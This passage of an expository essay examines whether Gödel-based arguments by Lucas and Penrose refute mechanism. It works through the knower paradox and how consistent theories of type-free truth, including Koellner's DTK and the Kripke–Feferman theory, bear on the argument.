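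This leaves Gödel's more modest point that if I am a machine, I cannot prove which one. In *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Shapiro (2006) adds that I could still have very good inductive evidence of which machine I am. On this view, the empirical discovery that worried Chalmers remains possible, because evidence from a brain scan is not mathematical proof and need not be among the things F can prove.

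### The older argument and the paradox of the knower

The same paradox bears on Lucas's argument, which does not mention (T) or (Nec). In a 2025 blog post, *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reads K as "I know" and goes through the first five steps of the proof above. These steps use only the axioms of PA and one instance of the principle that whatever is known is true. I seem to know all of these, and I can follow the proof, so I should come to know G. But the proof establishes that I do not know G.

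Schwarz thinks the easiest way out is to deny that one can come to know G by going through its proof. But Lucas relies on this kind of step when he has a human work through Gödel's reasoning and thereby see that a Gödel sentence is true. If the step can fail for G, Lucas needs a reason to trust it in his own case. Schwarz also suggests that our concepts of mathematical knowledge and belief are subtly inconsistent, which is harmless in most contexts but makes them unable to support a serious philosophical argument. This should worry mechanists too, since mechanism is a thesis about what an ideal mind can prove.

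A commenter on the post suspected that the puzzle was only the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true") in disguise. If "known" is replaced with "true, while the sky is blue", much the same reasoning proves that the sky is not blue, so the source of the problem would be truth rather than knowledge. Schwarz had tried to forestall this objection with a second paradox, about belief, which does not assume that beliefs are true. It purports to show that I cannot consistently believe that my mathematical beliefs are consistent. Schwarz conceded a gap in April 2026, because I might believe this in plain English without believing the enormous arithmetical sentence that encodes it. The derivation in Chalmers's review avoids the gap because its reasoner asserts the formal sentence ¬B(false) from the outset. Anyone who attributes the whole problem to truth still has to say which of Chalmers's four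 assumptions fails.

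## Whether a consistent theory of truth can rescue the argument

Gödel thought that solving paradoxes like the one that (T) and (Nec) produce would make it possible to refute mechanism. The logician Hao Wang, who reconstructed his conversations with Gödel in *A Logical Journey* (1996), reports him as saying that if the "intensional paradoxes" could be cleared up, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". These paradoxes concern notions such as proof, knowledge and belief. Gödel does not explain in this remark how the proof would go, but he expected there to be one someday, as Koellner explains in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*.

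### Moving the paradox into the theory of truth

Koellner and Stern independently tried to follow up the remark by treating truth as the source of the trouble. Put as a single general statement, (T) becomes

(TK) for all x, K(x) → T(x),

where T(x) means that x is true. Truth has its own paradox, the liar, here a sentence λ that is equivalent to "λ is not true". But logicians have several consistent theories of type-free truth, and one can adopt any of them and add (TK). Stern also replaces (Nec) with a more cautious rule, which allows us to infer K(φ) once we have proved that φ is *true*. These additions cannot create a new contradiction. If we read K as "true" throughout, (TK) becomes the triviality that whatever is true is true, and the new rule becomes equally trivial.

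The Myhill–Montague sentence G is equivalent to "G is not absolutely provable". If our theory of truth lets us infer φ from T(φ), then (TK) still yields (T), and we can prove G as before. (Nec) would then give us K(G) and a contradiction. But the new rule requires a proof that G is true, which a consistent theory does not supply.

### Determinate sentences

Koellner used DT, a theory of truth that Feferman published in 2008 and, according to *The Modal Logics of Kripke-Feferman Truth* (2020), preferred to his other systems. Feferman took from Bertrand Russell the idea that a predicate makes sense only for certain things. Truth makes sense for determinate sentences, meaning those that are true or have a true negation. Every sentence of arithmetic is determinate, but the liar sentence is not. As a rule, a compound sentence is indeterminate if any of its parts is. DT allows the step from T(φ)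 to φ for every sentence, but the step from φ to T(φ) only for determinate ones.

Koellner's system DTK adds K, an operator for absolute provability, to DT. *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (Corradini and Galvan 2024) sets out its main principles: whatever is absolutely provable holds, and every theorem of PA is absolutely provable. For other sentences, inferring K(φ) requires proving both φ and that φ is determinate.

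Penrose's argument fails in DTK at two steps because "I am F" is indeterminate. It states that F and K agree on every sentence of the language, including the liar and others with no definite truth value. To get from line 1 to line 2, Penrose has to show that F′ is sound. Since "I am F" is an axiom of F′, he has to suppose "I am F" and infer that it is true, which DTK allows only for determinate sentences. At line 5 he infers that the conditional "if I am F, then G(F′)" is absolutely provable, but this conditional is also indeterminate because its antecedent is.

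DTK is consistent, and Koellner shows that it proves Gödel's disjunction both for all sentences of its language and for arithmetic alone, but only the arithmetical version is determinate. The interesting form of "the mind is not a machine" is therefore the arithmetical one, that no formal system proves exactly those statements of arithmetic that K covers. Koellner proves that DTK can neither prove nor refute this claim, provided that what DTK proves about arithmetic is correct. The same holds for the claim that some arithmetical statements are absolutely undecidable, meaning that no human proof could ever settle them. Both results hold even with stronger principles about K. According to Cheng, Koellner concludes that the two claims are either too indefinite to have an answer or about as good examples of absolutely undecidable statements as we are likely to find.

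That conclusion depends on DTK's account of proof, to which a defender of Penrose can fairly object. The sentence G above is a theorem of DTK with a short proof that anyone can follow, yet DTK does not count it as absolutely provable, even though K was supposed to cover proof by any means. Changing the theory of truth is unlikely to help. In *On Classical Determinate Truth*, Castaldo and Nicolai (2024) recall a point Reinhardt had already discussed, that any theory limiting the equivalence of φ and T(φ) to determinate sentences will prove some sentences that are not determinate. And if we lift DTK's restriction and count every theorem as absolutely provable, the Myhill–Montague contradiction returns. The objection therefore casts doubt on whether K captures what people mean by proof, but it does not rescue Penrose's argument.

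### Restricting "I am F" to arithmetic

Corradini and Galvan (2022), in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System*, try to save the two steps. "I am F" is indeterminate because it covers too many sentences, so they restrict it to the claim that F and K agree on all sentences of arithmetic, which is determinate. In DTK we can then infer that this claim is true from the supposition that it holds, and the conditional in line 5 also becomes determinate. They conclude that if a formal system matches the mind in arithmetic, humans can know at least one true *non-arithmetical* statement that the system cannot derive. They do not conclude that no such system exists.

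The first of the two steps still seems to have a gap. By (†), F′ proves an arithmetical statement φ exactly when F proves "if F and K agree on arithmetic, then φ". That conditional mentions K, so it is not a sentence of arithmetic, and the supposition does not imply that F is right about such sentences. Suppose some program lists exactly the arithmetical statements that K covers. Let F be the corresponding system with the extra axiom that F and K do not agree on arithmetic. The axiom yields no new theorems of arithmetic, because if we read K as applying to nothing, it means only that F proves something. So F and K do agree on arithmetic, and the axiom is false. F′ adds the negation of this axiom, so it is inconsistent and proves everything, including G(F′). G(F′) is therefore false, and line 3 fails for this F. To exclude such cases, the argument needs the further premise that F is also right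 about K.

Even if we grant the result, it does not overturn Koellner's theorem, as Corradini and Galvan accept. Mechanism in this debate concerns mathematical statements, and the statement that the system does not prove is not purely mathematical. They reply that it is reasonable to compare mind and machine more broadly. Penrose would probably agree, since his line 5 treats reasoning about one's own proofs as part of what F must capture. But the result does not refute a mechanist who claims only that some program matches us in arithmetic.

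Their 2024 note adds that a difference between mind and machine need not favour the mind, because a machine might prove arithmetical statements that no human could. They argue that nobody could then know that the machine is consistent, but their proof wrongly assumes that a consistent system proves only true statements of arithmetic. This holds for P-sentences but not in general. Take PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. We know by the second incompleteness theorem that this system is consistent, yet it proves a false statement, which no human can prove. The claim becomes correct if "sound" replaces "consistent".

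### The principles of truth that Penrose needs

DTK is one theory among many, and Koellner acknowledges that it is hard to see how anyone could survey every possible theory of type-free truth. In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern gets around this by asking what a theory would have to contain for Penrose's own steps to go through. Koellner had identified three principles, (TK), (T-In) and (Nec), and Stern finds that the argument needs two more:

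- (TK): whatever is absolutely provable is true. This gives line 1.
- (T-In): φ → T(φ), for every sentence φ. On the supposition "I am F", this makes the extra axiom of F′ true.
- (T-Imp): if "A → B" and A are both true, so is B. F′ contains everything that follows from F and the new axiom together, so true axioms are not enough unless truth carries over to their consequences.
- (TB): T(φ) ↔ φ, for every arithmetical sentence φ. Line 3 needs this to get from the truth of G(F′) to G(F′) itself.
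- (Nec), unchanged. This gives line 5.

With all five, every step is valid. But (T-In), (T-Imp) and (TB) already contradict each other, a result that Stern credits to logical folklore. The liar is enough to show it:

1. T(λ). If λ were not true, λ would hold, since that is what it says, and by (T-In) it would be true after all.
2. T(T(λ)), from 1 by (T-In).
3. T(¬T(λ)). The conditional "if λ, then λ is not true" is a theorem, so by (T-In) it is true. Line 1 and (T-Imp) do the rest.
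4. T(0 = 1). Lines 2 and 3 make a sentence and its negation both true, and by (T-In) and (T-Imp) anything that follows from them is true as well.
5. 0 = 1, by (TB).

Like the Myhill–Montague proof, this one doesn't use mechanism, and unlike that proof it doesn't use K either. Without (T-Imp), the other four principles are consistent but too weak to refute mechanism. Stern shows this with models in which "true" applies to all true sentences of arithmetic and to every sentence outside arithmetic. In these models K applies to exactly the theorems of a formal system, so mechanism holds.

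Limiting (TK), (T-In) and (Nec) to sentences without the word "true" does not rescue the argument, because K can still apply to itself. The restriction would block the liar, which applies truth to itself, and Penrose's argument seems to permit it, since no line explicitly calls a sentence containing "true" true. But the sentence G does not mention truth. If G is absolutely provable, then by (TK) it is true. In that case ¬G also holds, so by (T-In) ¬G is true as well, and we reach 0 = 1 as before. So G is not absolutely provable, and the Myhill–Montague proof continues to its contradiction. To block that proof, we would have to ban K from applying to sentences about K, but line 5 of Penrose's argument applies K to such a sentence.

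Stern also considers the ban a cheat. Penrose holds that the mind can perceive its own soundness, so (TK) should itself be absolutely provable. (TK) then implies its own truth, even though it contains the word "true".

Stern concludes from these results that Penrose's argument cannot be fixed. A defender could still look for a restriction that admits the conditional in line 5 and excludes G, but this proposal would face the same difficulties as it did for (T) and (Nec).

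### The liar sentence or its negation

Gödel's remark implied only that some proof would succeed, not that Penrose's would. Stern constructs a quite different argument in the companion article, *Proving that the Mind Is Not a Machine?* It uses the Kripke–Feferman theory (KF), in which Feferman turned Saul Kripke's account of truth into axioms with classical logic. Only two of its principles matter here. The first is that if "A or B" is true, then A is true or B is true. The second, (T-Out), allows the step from T(φ) to φ for every φ. Together with PA and (TK), these principles are consistent.

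Suppose that K covers exactly what follows by classical logic from the axioms of some formal system F.

1. Everything F proves is true, by the supposition and (TK).
2. F proves "λ or not λ", because this is a law of classical logic and follows from any axioms whatever.
3. So "λ or not λ" is true.
4. So either λ is true or its negation is.
5. In both cases ¬λ holds. If λ is true, then ¬λ, because λ is equivalent to "λ is not true". If ¬λ is true, then ¬λ by (T-Out).
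6. But ¬λ is equivalent to "λ is true", and (T-Out) then gives λ. This is a contradiction, so K does not coincide with F.

The argument doesn't require us to know which system we are, since line 2 holds for every system. The shorter derivation, which replaced (Nec) with Löb's conditions, was weaker because it did require this knowledge.

Stern nevertheless finds the argument unconvincing. KF reasons classically, so it proves "λ or not λ", but it also proves that this sentence is not true, because neither half is true. The debate about Gödel's disjunction assumes that whatever a good axiomatic theory proves is true. KF violates that assumption by its own account of truth, and the argument works only because of this violation. Stern thinks that any attempt to refute mechanism in classical logic by supposing "I am F" and deriving a contradiction from F's soundness will depend on a similar mismatch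 between what a theory proves and what is true according to it.

The argument also distinguishes the ideal mind from every system with classical logic by something the mind fails to prove. Each such system can prove "λ or not λ", but by (TK) the mind cannot, because the sentence is not true. Failing to prove a law of logic is hardly what Gödel meant when he wrote of a mind that "infinitely surpasses" machines.

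A mechanist can still escape by rejecting line 2, which relies on what Stern calls orthodoxy about logic, the view that any system worth considering proves all the laws of classical logic. Mechanism does not require this if it means only that a program could list exactly what K covers, since the program could leave out "λ or not λ". Koellner works with this broader notion of a machine. This matters because DT also contains the two principles about truth that Stern uses, so with orthodoxy about logic the same six lines would go through in DTK. They would not affect Koellner's result about arithmetic, because the liar is not an arithmetical sentence.

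Someone who accepts both KF and orthodoxy about logic can get more from the argument. The philosopher Tim Maudlin defends KF in *Truth and Paradox* (2004) as the right solution to the paradoxes of truth, and adds rules about what one may assert. Under these rules, we may assert and even believe theorems of KF that are not true, as long as we do not believe that they are true, but we may not assert their negations. A follower of Maudlin may therefore assert that the mind is not a machine, and may not assert that it is. But the follower may not add that "the mind is not a machine" is *true*, because KF cannot prove that, and must also assert "λ or not λ" while holding that no ideal mathematician could prove it. This is coherent if proof guarantees truth and permissible assertion does not, but few people who wanted to refute mechanism will have wanted such a position.

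Other theories of truth avoid the mismatch. In Castaldo and Nicolai's theories, all the laws of classical logic are true, including "λ or not λ", and a true disjunction still has a true disjunct. But these theories lack (T-Out) for indeterminate sentences, so Stern's derivation fails when it applies that principle to the liar and its negation.
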